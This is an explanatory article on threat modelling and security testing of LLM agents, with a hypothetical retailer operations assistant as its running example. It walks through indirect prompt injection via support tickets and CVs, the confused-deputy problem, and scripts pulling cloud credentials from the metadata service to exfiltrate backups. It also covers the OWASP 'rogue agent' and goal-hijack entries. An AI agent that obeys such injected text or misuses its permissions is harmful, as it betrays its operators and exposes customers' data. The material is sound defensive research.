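# Security evaluation of LLM agents across application, orchestration and cloud infrastructure

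## What is an LLM agent made of, and what does a security evaluation examine?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or restarting a server. Companies usually run these programs on cloud machines, under a cloud identity with its own permissions. Security testers try to find out what an attacker could make the whole system do, so they examine the model, the software around it and the machines it runs on.

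The software around the model matters because it turns the model's text into actions. A model on its own answers a question in one pass. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working towards a goal over many stages, adjusting to the result of each action.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the agent loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The orchestration code around a model is called the harness, and it handles most of the work in the loop.

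1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this pass. In Codex that includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may do without asking, the conversation so far and the user's new message.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
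3. The harness checks the request against whatever rules it has and, if the request passes, carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls before then.

An agent affects the outside world only in the third step, and the check there can be minimal. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of two agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. If a developer gives the model a refund tool and adds no check, the model supplies the amount and destination,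 and the framework executes the refund.

The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. The step from model to tool crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

The fourth step crosses another. If a tool call returns a web page or an email, a stranger's text enters the same context as the operator's instructions, and the model chooses its next action after reading both. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the sequence of tool calls as emerging from the model's processing of a context that includes untrusted data. Because nobody fixes that sequence in advance, a reviewer can't list what the agent will do, as they could after reading an ordinary program, and has to work from what the tools would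 permit.

### Three layers

Dividing an agent into three layers is useful because different teams often own them and they fail in different ways. The application layer is the user-facing program, with its prompts, inputs (including any documents it retrieves) and outputs. The orchestration layer is the software that assembles the context, carries out tool calls, keeps memory and, if there are several agents, passes messages between them. Many orchestration layers now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. The cloud infrastructure layer consists of the identities, computing, network, storage and managed services that the other two layers run on.

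Some papers describe the stack differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides it into seven layers, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides it into an interface, a core and a runtime.

Most of the parts that interest an attacker straddle two of the three layers.

| Part | Where it sits |
|---|---|
| Model | Runs on cloud machines, often those of an outside provider. The orchestration layer calls it and acts on its output. |
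| Memory | The orchestration layer governs what goes in and what comes back into the context. Cloud storage holds the entries. |
| Tools | The orchestration layer offers them to the model and dispatches the calls. The code behind a tool may run on the agent's own machines or on someone else's. |
| Credentials | The cloud platform or an outside service issues them. The harness and the tools use them. |
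| Sandbox | An isolated environment meant to limit what executed code can reach. Cloud computing often supplies the isolation, and the harness determines which tools run inside it. |

The last row often causes needless confusion. Codex has a sandbox, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A tester who is told that an agent runs in a sandbox therefore needs to check whether that is true for each tool.

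A well-defended cloud does not by itself secure an agent running on it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one product assumed it would, because the same infrastructure had already hosted ordinary applications. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that an agent differs because the model decides which tools to call and which data to fetch, based on what it has just read. An attacker who can get text into the context therefore doesn't need to get past the login.

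### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or plant it in something the agent will read later (indirect injection), and in the indirect case may never have had access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate gets the model to approve a CV by hiding a line in it that tells the model to do so.

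In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent, because a model receives one stream of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, with no built-in line between instructions and data. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to favour the real instructions, marking off outside content or scanning for suspicious text. He thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as SQL injection was.

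An LLM agent can be seen as a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent with access to show everyone's salary. Let **R** be the set of permitted (identity, resource) pairs. The agent is a confused deputy when (employee, database) is not in **R**, (agent, database) is in **R**, and the agent runs the query for the employee anyway.

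*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that request is allowed. The salary query involves no stolen password and passes authentication twice, once for the employee and once for the agent, but nothing checks whose authority the agent is using.

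Indirect prompt injection causes the same failure, but the orders now come from an outsider, and the employee may have asked for something harmless. The agent still holds every permission it uses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

### Least privilege, execution roles and the metadata service

If developers cannot reliably stop an agent from being confused, they can still limit its authority. Least privilege is the rule that each program should hold only the permissions its job requires. This rule is hard to apply to agents because an agent's job changes with every request, while its permissions tend to stay the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for permissions that follow the user's current goal and that operators can revoke.

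David C relays a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. The rule comes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading email from strangers could then do only what a stranger could do. The rule is simple but probably too restrictive for many products, because people buy an agent that reads support tickets so that it will act on them.

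On a cloud platform, permissions attach to identities, and programs have identities just as people do. The execution role is the cloud identity whose permissions the agent's code uses. It might allow reading one storage area and writing to another. To use the role, running code must present temporary credentials, which it can get from the metadata service, an internal cloud address. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its metadata service so that customers would not have to write secret keys into their programs or distribute them by hand, according to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. Only software on the machine can reach the address, and the credentials expire and renew automatically.

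This is a good design for code that a developer wrote and reviewed. But an agent may also run code that the model has just written after reading a stranger's email. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers the company's service for hosting agents, warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials by calling the metadata service.

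A sandbox can work as intended and still let code inside it reach resources outside. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each user session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys afterwards, and code inside cannot reach other customers' workloads. But the code can reach any resources outside the machine that the execution role permits.

AWS advises customers to keep the role narrow and to give it no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. The second restriction prevents the problem in the salary example, because the employee cannot use the agent to gain extra access. It does little against indirect injection, where an outsider uses the agent to act with a legitimate user's rights.

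AWS is responsible for isolating the virtual machines and for the network infrastructure, while the customer is responsible for access controls, the agent's code and preventing prompt injection. This is true even if AWS supplies the harness, which AWS describes as adding no security layer between the caller and the virtual machine.

### Answers, actions and deployments

Testers can evaluate a model's answers, an agent's actions or a whole deployment, and a good result in one says little about the others.

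A tester evaluates a model's answers by sending it prompts, without giving it tools, and judging its replies, for instance whether it refuses to write malware. Shahriar and colleagues cite several studies in which putting a model inside an agent made it more vulnerable, because its safety training did not carry over reliably once it had tools and memory.

To evaluate actions, a tester gives the model imitation tools, plants an injection in something it will read and records which calls it attempts. Judging each call separately can be misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that looks up an employee, reads a payroll record and changes a bank account, where each step is routine but together they amount to theft. Tests with imitation tools also measure only attempts. Mellafe Zuvic notes that his attack success rates count unauthorized calls that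 a model tried to make, with real consequences blocked, and are not breach rates.

Whether an attempted call takes effect depends on the deployment. Mellafe Zuvic shows this with a fixed piece of model output, a call that redirects a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Under LangChain's default handling, the account changed. He then routed the identical call through a checker that compares the account with a list the operator keeps out of the model's reach, and the checker blocked it. The payment system was a mock-up and he wrote the checker himself, so the test demonstrates the principle but guarantees nothing about a real product. Holding the model's output fixed is still useful because it lets a tester examine everything downstream without waiting for the model to misbehave.

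Evaluation of deployments is the least developed of the three. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that existing benchmarks underrepresent risks that depend on how an agent is deployed. Deployment is also the part most companies can change, because they control the tool definitions, sandboxes and policies around a provider's model but cannot retrain the model itself.

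In the CV example, the harm an injection can do depends on what the model is connected to and what it can do without approval. If the model only writes a score for each CV, which a recruiter sees next to the original document, a successful injection gets one weak candidate a better score, and the recruiter may well notice. But suppose the company also connects the model to its mailbox and personnel database so that it can arrange interviews, and lets it act without approval. A hidden line in a CV could then instruct it to reply with the staff's home addresses. The model is no easier to fool in the second case, so a test of its answers would give the same result in both.

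Requiring human approval helps if the person can see what is at stake. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that a confirmation prompt describe the action's actual effect, such as the recipients and the attachment, because the recruiter can't learn this from a prompt that only says "continue?"

### An example: the operations assistant

A hypothetical agent will make the later tests easier to follow. An online retailer runs its shop on a public cloud, and its engineers use a cloud-operations assistant to diagnose failures. An engineer types a question into a chat window, and the assistant reads error logs and support tickets, looks for a cause and proposes a repair. Customers write the tickets, and website visitors in effect write parts of the logs, because an error message often records the request that caused it.

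The harness calls a model from an outside provider. It reaches its tools through three MCP servers: one searches logs, one reads and answers tickets, and one restarts services. An engineer must approve every restart. Log searches, ticket replies and the short scripts that the model writes to analyse logs need no approval. The assistant keeps notes on past incidents and recalls them in later sessions.

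The scripts run in a sandbox, which is a fresh virtual machine for each session. They run under an execution role, which they can use through the metadata service. The role can read the log storage. It can also read the nightly database backups, because somebody reused it from an older project. The sandbox allows outbound connections so that scripts can download a library when they need one.

Each of these choices is defensible, or at least ordinary, but together they form an attack path, a sequence of steps from an attacker's entry point to a harm. A customer's ticket carries an injection into the context, the model writes a script, the harness runs it without approval, and the script obtains the role's credentials and sends the customer database out through the open network connection. None of these steps triggers the approval rule for restarts. If the retailer removes the backup permission,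 the same ticket can still cause the model to write the script, but the script can reach only logs.

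## How is a threat model drawn up across the three layers?

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, where they could get in and what harm they could do. The path from a customer's ticket to the retailer's database was easy to see because the example contains little else. In a real deployment, testers have to search for such paths among many tools and permissions, so they draw up a threat model to decide where to look first.

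Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt a risk-assessment guide from the US standards agency NIST to LLM agents. Their procedure starts from the harm and works back to the attacker. With a last step added for testers, who need to know when an attack has worked, it goes roughly like this:

1. List the assets and the harm that would follow from losing each one.
2. List the actors and the access each has at the start.
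3. Draw how data moves through the system, and mark the entry points and trust boundaries.
4. Trace attack paths from the entry points to the harms.
5. State what observable result counts as success on each path.

### Assets and actors

For each asset, Van hamme and colleagues ask what the business would lose if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. They applied this to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a hypothetical setup where a lone developer uses it to help run a booking website. They identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, and rated eight of the scenarios as high impact. The website's customers count as an asset because an attacker who controls the agent can send them messages they will trust.

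The retailer's assets include the customer database, its nightly backups, the logs, the role's credentials, the assistant's notes and the running shop. The assistant doesn't need the backups for its job, so a tester who lists only what it needs will miss them. Starting from what the execution role can read avoids this omission.

Actors differ mainly in what they can do before the attack begins. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. The paper lists the access each type of actor has in normal operation and the access it could get only by compromising something. The same distinction applies to the retailer.

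| Actor | Access at the start | Access still to be gained |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only plant content | Can write a ticket, or send a web request that ends up in an error log | The chat window, the tools and every cloud permission |
| Ordinary user | An engineer who can question the assistant and approve restarts | Data that the engineer's own account cannot open |
| Malicious tool supplier | Runs one MCP server, and so writes its tool descriptions and results | The other servers and the execution role |
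| Insider with some cloud permissions | Can, for example, write to the log storage | Whatever the insider's own account does not allow |

An outsider has the least access but may be the most likely attacker. Van hamme and colleagues consider a malicious customer the most realistic adversary in their OpenClaw case, because customers have a motive, need little skill and can legitimately email the agent.

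A tool supplier's text reaches the model more reliably, because the harness puts tool descriptions into the context even if nobody opens a ticket. How much influence this gives the supplier depends on the system's design. In the payments study, the operator of a server shared by the buyer's and the seller's agents can influence both sides of a sale.

Ordinary cloud security already deals with insiders, but an agent gives them another way to attack. Someone who can write to the retailer's log storage but can't read the backups could plant text in the logs and wait for the assistant to act on it.

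Aviv and colleagues attribute intent only to people and organisations, not to components. They assume that an attacker who takes over a component gains all its permissions, and that colluding actors pool their access. This avoids a separate entry for every possible conspiracy.

Some harms occur without an attacker. In one OpenClaw scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition, and the agent cancels the paid ones too. Testers who list only adversaries would miss this, although the same remedy may also stop an attacker.

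### Entry points and boundaries

The retailer's engineers would probably name the chat window and the tickets as entry points. The diagram should also show the error logs, the tool descriptions and results, the notes recalled from earlier sessions and the libraries that scripts download. If an injection from a ticket is saved in the notes, it could affect a session weeks later.

Besides the two trust boundaries in the agent loop, the diagram should mark where a script starts running under the role and where data leaves, through the network or in a reply to a ticket.

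The diagram also has to show where each tool runs, since a sandbox may not cover them all. Van hamme and colleagues note that OpenClaw can run its commands in a container, but its messaging tool and browser run outside it.

### STRIDE

Once the diagram exists, analysts need a way to think of threats they might otherwise forget. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a post from a security consultancy. Its name comes from six classes of threat, each of which has an example in the retailer's assistant:

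- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else, as when an outsider poses as an engineer in the chat.
- **Tampering** is altering data or code, such as the assistant's notes.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when no reliable record exists, as when an engineer denies having approved a restart.
- **Information disclosure** is the release of data to someone who should not have it, such as the backups.
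- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable, for instance by triggering endless log searches.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that nobody granted, as when an engineer uses the assistant to read a database closed to them.

Critics say that STRIDE fits agents badly. Huang (2025) argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that it does not cover attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data, and that it handles unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents poorly. Bishop Fox objects that threat modellers usually sort the parts of a system into processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, but an agent can be all of these at once. An agent may also be a trusted insider in one process and a potentially malicious outsider in another.

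*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six STRIDE classes but broadens them. Tampering also covers contaminated training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules. That definition suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an engineer who uses the assistant to read a forbidden database has gained privileges in the original sense, whether or not the model broke a rule.

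STRIDE covers the harm in the ticket attack, which is information disclosure. It is less helpful for identifying the cause, because almost every component in the attack works as its designers intended. An analyst who asks what could go wrong at each component may find nothing to report.

In *AAGATE*, Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) call STRIDE "insufficient" for agents, but Huang created the framework they recommend instead. His 2025 post compares the two methods by argument and reports no trial in which analysts applied both to the same system. He also recommends STRIDE as a starting point in that post, and Bishop Fox expects people to use both methods.

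### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published Huang's alternative, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| MAESTRO layer | In the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The outside provider's model |
| 2. Data operations | Logs, tickets and stored notes |
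| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The sandbox, the execution role and the metadata service |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Whatever records of tool calls the retailer keeps and reviews |
| 6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others | The approval rule for restarts |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The engineers, the customers and the MCP servers |

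An analyst using MAESTRO works through six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers.
2. Look for threats within each layer.
3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan remedies.
6. Put the remedies in place, monitor the system and update the model as it changes.

Security teams seem to fall behind on threat modeling. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes teams that already have agents in production but don't yet have threat models in place.

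The third step matters most for an agent on a cloud platform. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container in layer 4, reaches a running agent and plants false data in the agent's data store in layer 2. The next model update is trained on that data, which corrupts layer 1. A different team might own each of those layers, and none would see the whole attack by examining only its own layer.

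The ticket attack also crosses layers. It starts with a customer in layer 7, arrives as data in layer 2, changes the model's choice in layer 1, passes through the harness in layer 3 and reaches the backups through the role in layer 4. But MAESTRO gives little guidance on finding such a path. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat, including data leakage and privilege escalation, and tells analysts to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect the others, but doesn't give them a systematic way to do it.

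The lists for individual layers also have gaps. The layer 4 list includes tampered container images and hijacked computing power, but not an execution role that can read too much. The layer 6 entries all concern AI agents used as security tools, which the retailer doesn't have.

Huang and colleagues apply the mapping to a real design, a governance platform that runs on the container management system Kubernetes. All of the platform's outside actions pass through a single gateway, so an analyst can list them all there. In the retailer's assistant, actions leave through three MCP servers and the sandbox's own network connection, so its engineers have four places to check.

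A threat model can also give more weight to how the parts connect than to the layers. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to find 48 threats to the payment protocol, then assessed each in the deployment designs where it could occur. Eight scored in the high band in at least one of the five designs. Reusing an old payment authorization, for example, scored worse when several agents could do it at the same time.

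### Tracing attack paths

STRIDE and MAESTRO produce lists of threats, which an analyst still has to connect. Van hamme and colleagues connect them with attack trees. The harm is at the top of the tree, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve. The next level contains the techniques, which analysts pick from public catalogues such as the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS. The lowest level contains the specific ways of using each technique on the system being evaluated.

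Each way in is rated low, moderate or high in likelihood. An objective gets the highest rating among its ways in, since an attacker will choose the easiest. The whole harm gets the lowest rating among its objectives, since the attacker has to achieve all of them.

To steal customer records from OpenClaw, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. Cutting the container's network access blocks one route, but the data can still leave through email or links in chat messages, so the risk stays at the top of the scale. The risk falls to moderate only when the developer also restricts whom the agent can email and filters its links. The chance of prompt injection stays high in every case because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured attack rates, but the same reasoning applies to the retailer. Even if the retailer closes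 the sandbox's network connection, the assistant can still send stolen records in a ticket reply.

An attack graph combines many such paths in one diagram, and software can generate it. ATAG, which Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, built for applications with several agents, extends an older open-source tool called MulVAL. The analyst supplies facts about the system and rules for combining them. A rule has the form

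**L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ**

and means that L₀ holds if all of L₁ to Lₙ hold. One of ATAG's rules concludes that an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a known weakness of the right kind and nothing filters the input. That conclusion can then serve as a condition in the next rule.

Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner in which one agent picks the city, a second researches it and a third writes the itinerary. The first agent has no input filter, so the graph marks it as open to injection. The second takes the first agent's output and can reach the internet, so an attacker can steer it to a malicious page. In such an attack, the third agent turns the result into an itinerary that sends the traveller somewhere dangerous.

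To build such a graph, ATAG needs to know:

- which agents take user input and which produce the final output
- which tools each agent has and which outside services it reaches
- how the agents pass data to one another, including through shared memory
- which model each agent uses and what weaknesses that model has
- which guardrails are missing

The list of model weaknesses is the hardest to supply. Gandhi and colleagues started their own database with 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. Each record applies to a specific version, so the database goes out of date as providers replace their models. ATAG scores each path using attack success rates from these records, multiplying the scores of the conditions that a step requires.

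In the two case studies, Gandhi and colleagues wrote rules for particular attack scenarios and then found those attacks in the graphs. This shows that ATAG can represent a multi-step attack, but not that it would discover one its users had not thought of. Writing the rules also takes work. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) notes that MulVAL needs rules written by hand for each environment.

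ATAG leaves a bigger gap for the retailer. Its published facts describe agents, tools and models but no cloud roles, so a graph of the ticket attack would end when the script runs. The analyst would have to add that the script runs under a certain role, that code in the sandbox can reach the metadata service, that the role can read the backups and that the sandbox allows outbound connections. Tools such as KubeHound already build graphs of Kubernetes systems, but modelling the ticket attack requires the agent and the cloud in the same graph.

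Newer tools automate more of the search. *AgentLens* (2026) builds a graph of an agent, including its guardrails, and traces paths from the places where untrusted content enters to security-critical operations. It discards any path contained in another, then has a language model write a test for each path it selects.

### What counts as success

A threat model needs a more specific test of success than "the assistant is compromised." For the ticket attack, the retailer could put a fake customer record in a test copy of the backups and count an attempt as successful only if that record leaves the sandbox. Testers should also note how far each failed attempt got, because different teams will act on the result depending on whether the model ignored the ticket or the role blocked the script.

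The threat model should cover misuse that looks legitimate. Aviv and colleagues distinguish payments made without valid authorization from payments that have a valid signature but that the user never wanted, because an attacker manipulated the agent before the signing. A tester who looked only for forged signatures would miss the second kind.

### A worked path

Some invented numbers show how the layers combine. Suppose the model follows the instruction in a malicious ticket in 10% of attempts. The script check that the retailer added to the harness lets the resulting call through in half of those cases. The role can read the backups, so the last step always succeeds.

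**Chance per attempt = 0.10 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.05**

A 5% chance may look tolerable, but an attacker can send more than one ticket. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

**1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92**

or about 92%. If the retailer finds a model that follows the instruction half as often, the figure falls only to about 72%. If it removes the role's permission to read the backups, the last factor becomes zero, and so does the chance of success on this path, however many tickets arrive.

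The assumption of independence may well be wrong. Suppose one wording in twenty always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but an attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 50 times has a 5% chance of success overall, not 92%. The retailer might also notice the odd tickets and block the sender. But an attacker who learns from the assistant's replies could improve with each attempt and have a higher chance of success than the formula's estimate.

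The first two figures can be multiplied only if the 50% comes from calls that followed a successful injection. If the retailer measured its check on ordinary faulty scripts, the rate could be quite different for scripts that an attacker designed to look routine.

Even with measured rates, the result would not forecast a breach, because it leaves out whether anyone will attack, how often the assistant will read the tickets and when the provider will change the model. It is better for comparing remedies. Van hamme and colleagues use three coarse levels instead of percentages, and they warn that their method may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

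The zero is more reliable than the other figures because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But it applies only to the backups, and only while the permission stays removed. The scripts can still read the logs, so if those contain passwords or customer details, the retailer has another path to trace.

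## What do existing security frameworks cover, and what do they leave out?

Van hamme and colleagues filled in their attack trees from public catalogues of threats. The best-known come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Roughly, OWASP ranks the risks that developers should look at first, and MITRE records what attackers do. NIST publishes guidance for organisations on managing AI risk and a classification of attacks on AI systems. None of these documents is a test plan for a particular agent, though a company could easily mistake one for such a plan.

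### OWASP's two top-ten lists

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any program built on a language model, including chatbots without tools. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a high-level list of critical risks, such as prompt injection, insecure output handling, supply-chain weaknesses and disclosure of sensitive information. The 2025 edition also lists "excessive agency". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) explains this as giving an agent too much authority, such as the power to delete records or send emails, without enough oversight or technical limits.

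The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, was written specifically for agents. Some of its ten entries apply to the retailer's operations assistant better than others.

| Entry | Risk | In the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions in outside content change what the agent is trying to do | A ticket tells the assistant to copy data instead of diagnosing a fault |
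| ASI02 Tool misuse | A manipulated agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | The assistant puts stolen records in a ticket reply |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker gains the use of the agent's permissions | A script reads the backups through the execution role |
| ASI04 Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in or other component is malicious | An MCP server supplies a misleading tool description |
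| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run harmful code | The model writes a script because a ticket told it to |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted data affects the agent long afterwards | An injection survives in the incident notes |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | Does not arise with a single agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One compromised agent corrupts others | Does not arise with a single agent |
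| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve a harmful action because the agent sounds confident | An engineer approves a needless restart |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent pursues goals that conflict with its purpose | The assistant sends customers soothing replies instead of looking for the fault |

The ticket attack appears in at least three rows because it hijacks the agent's goal, runs unexpected code and abuses the role's privileges. The entries can suggest what an analyst should examine, but because they overlap, counting how many a system "passes" would not make much sense.

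This list is one of five documents from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The others catalogue threats and cover threat modeling with MAESTRO, controls for developers and operators, and links to regulation. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the controls include a policy check before each tool call, short-lived credentials, signed component lists and a way to roll back an agent's memory. Most of this does not appear in the list's ten headings.

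### MITRE ATLAS and the NIST documents

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, from reconnaissance to final impact. Nguyen and colleagues count 14 tactics and report that the Spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, including ways to plant false entries in the document collections that models search. ATLAS also has case studies of real attacks and a list of mitigations.

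Chang and colleagues rate ATLAS less favorably. They write that it does not prescribe controls, and they mark it "no" for coverage of tools and multi-agent systems. Nguyen and colleagues point to ATLAS mitigations such as code signing and access control for models, and they rate it the best of sixteen frameworks on attacks that exploit trust between agents. The disagreement is partly about what "prescribe" means, since MITRE can suggest a mitigation without requiring anyone to adopt it. But the conflicting ratings on multi-agent attacks are hard to explain that way, and they suggest that coverage ratings depend heavily on who does the rating.

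Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, so it may be slow to cover new ones. That is a drawback, but the reliance also means that a tester who picks a technique with a case study knows it has worked at least once.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (act on them). The Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the framework to generative models. It lists twelve risk categories, includes direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, and recommends red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack.

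The third document, a 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, is closer to what a tester needs. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, it covers evasion (inputs that cause a wrong answer), poisoning (corrupted training data) and privacy attacks. For generative systems, it covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, with mitigations for each. NIST states that the taxonomy's terms and definitions are not exhaustive.

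NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has issued a request for information, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in response. They report that NIST and OWASP are developing guidelines for multi-agent systems, covering policy enforcement while agents run, identity across agents and trust in the supply chain.

### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues compared sixteen frameworks by scoring each against the same list of threats. They describe their work in four phases:

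1. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems, 86 chapters long.
2. They prompted a generative AI model to find threats to each part of those systems, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the candidates, which led to revisions and deletions.
3. They planned a literature search for each threat.
4. They began the searches, partly to learn which threats attackers already use. This phase is unfinished.

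The comparison divides the threats into 193 items in nine categories. Each framework scored 1 on an item for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate, indirect coverage and 3 for direct, specific mitigation. A framework's "coverage" is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

| Framework | Coverage | Share scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit, US Department of Defense | 62.2% | 4.7% |
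| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with the 2025 taxonomy | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| AI accountability framework, US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% | 0% |
| Responsible AI guidelines, US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% | 0% |

The 65.3% belongs to OWASP's whole suite of five documents, so it would be wrong to quote it for the Top 10 alone. It comes to 126 of the 193 items. OWASP scored a 3 on only 28 of these and a 2 on the other 98. The average score follows from the same shares, since every item earns at least 1 point, a covered item earns another and a directly addressed item earns a third:

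**1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798**

Nguyen and colleagues had set 2 as the minimum average they expected, and even the best framework fell short of it.

A framework can score 2 without including specific technical controls. Nguyen and colleagues write that the Government Accountability Office's framework has none, yet by their measure it covers 40.9% of the threats because it requires organisations to have oversight, records and monitoring. Those requirements may be useful to an auditor, but they don't show an engineer how to stop the ticket attack.

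The sixteen frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Because the scale starts at 1, at most 23% of the scores for non-determinism and 34% of those for data leakage were 2 or higher. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same input again. This affects testing because an assistant that ignores a malicious ticket in one run may obey it in another.

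The paper's abstract also claims that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". Taken literally, this is incompatible with OWASP's 65.3%, because a framework that covered less than half of every category would cover less than half of the total. The claim also conflicts with OWASP's average score of 2.16 for identity and provenance. Even if OWASP scored 3 on every item it covered and 1 on all the others, it would need to cover 58% of the items in that category to reach that average.

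A later chart caption makes the more plausible claim that no category's average reaches 1.6, the level at which Nguyen and colleagues consider that a majority of frameworks give meaningful coverage. So the 65.3% describes one framework across all the threats, while the "no majority" claim concerns all the frameworks within one category. That claim still depends on the 1.6 threshold, which the paper does not derive. Memory poisoning averaged 1.578, so if few of its scores were 3s, more than half were 2s.

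A model asked to find threats to every component will probably find some for each, whether or not anyone would bother with the attack. One certified professional is a weak check on 1,700 candidates. Nguyen and colleagues state that the items are plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They don't explain in their method section who assigned the scores or whether a second person would have given the same ones.

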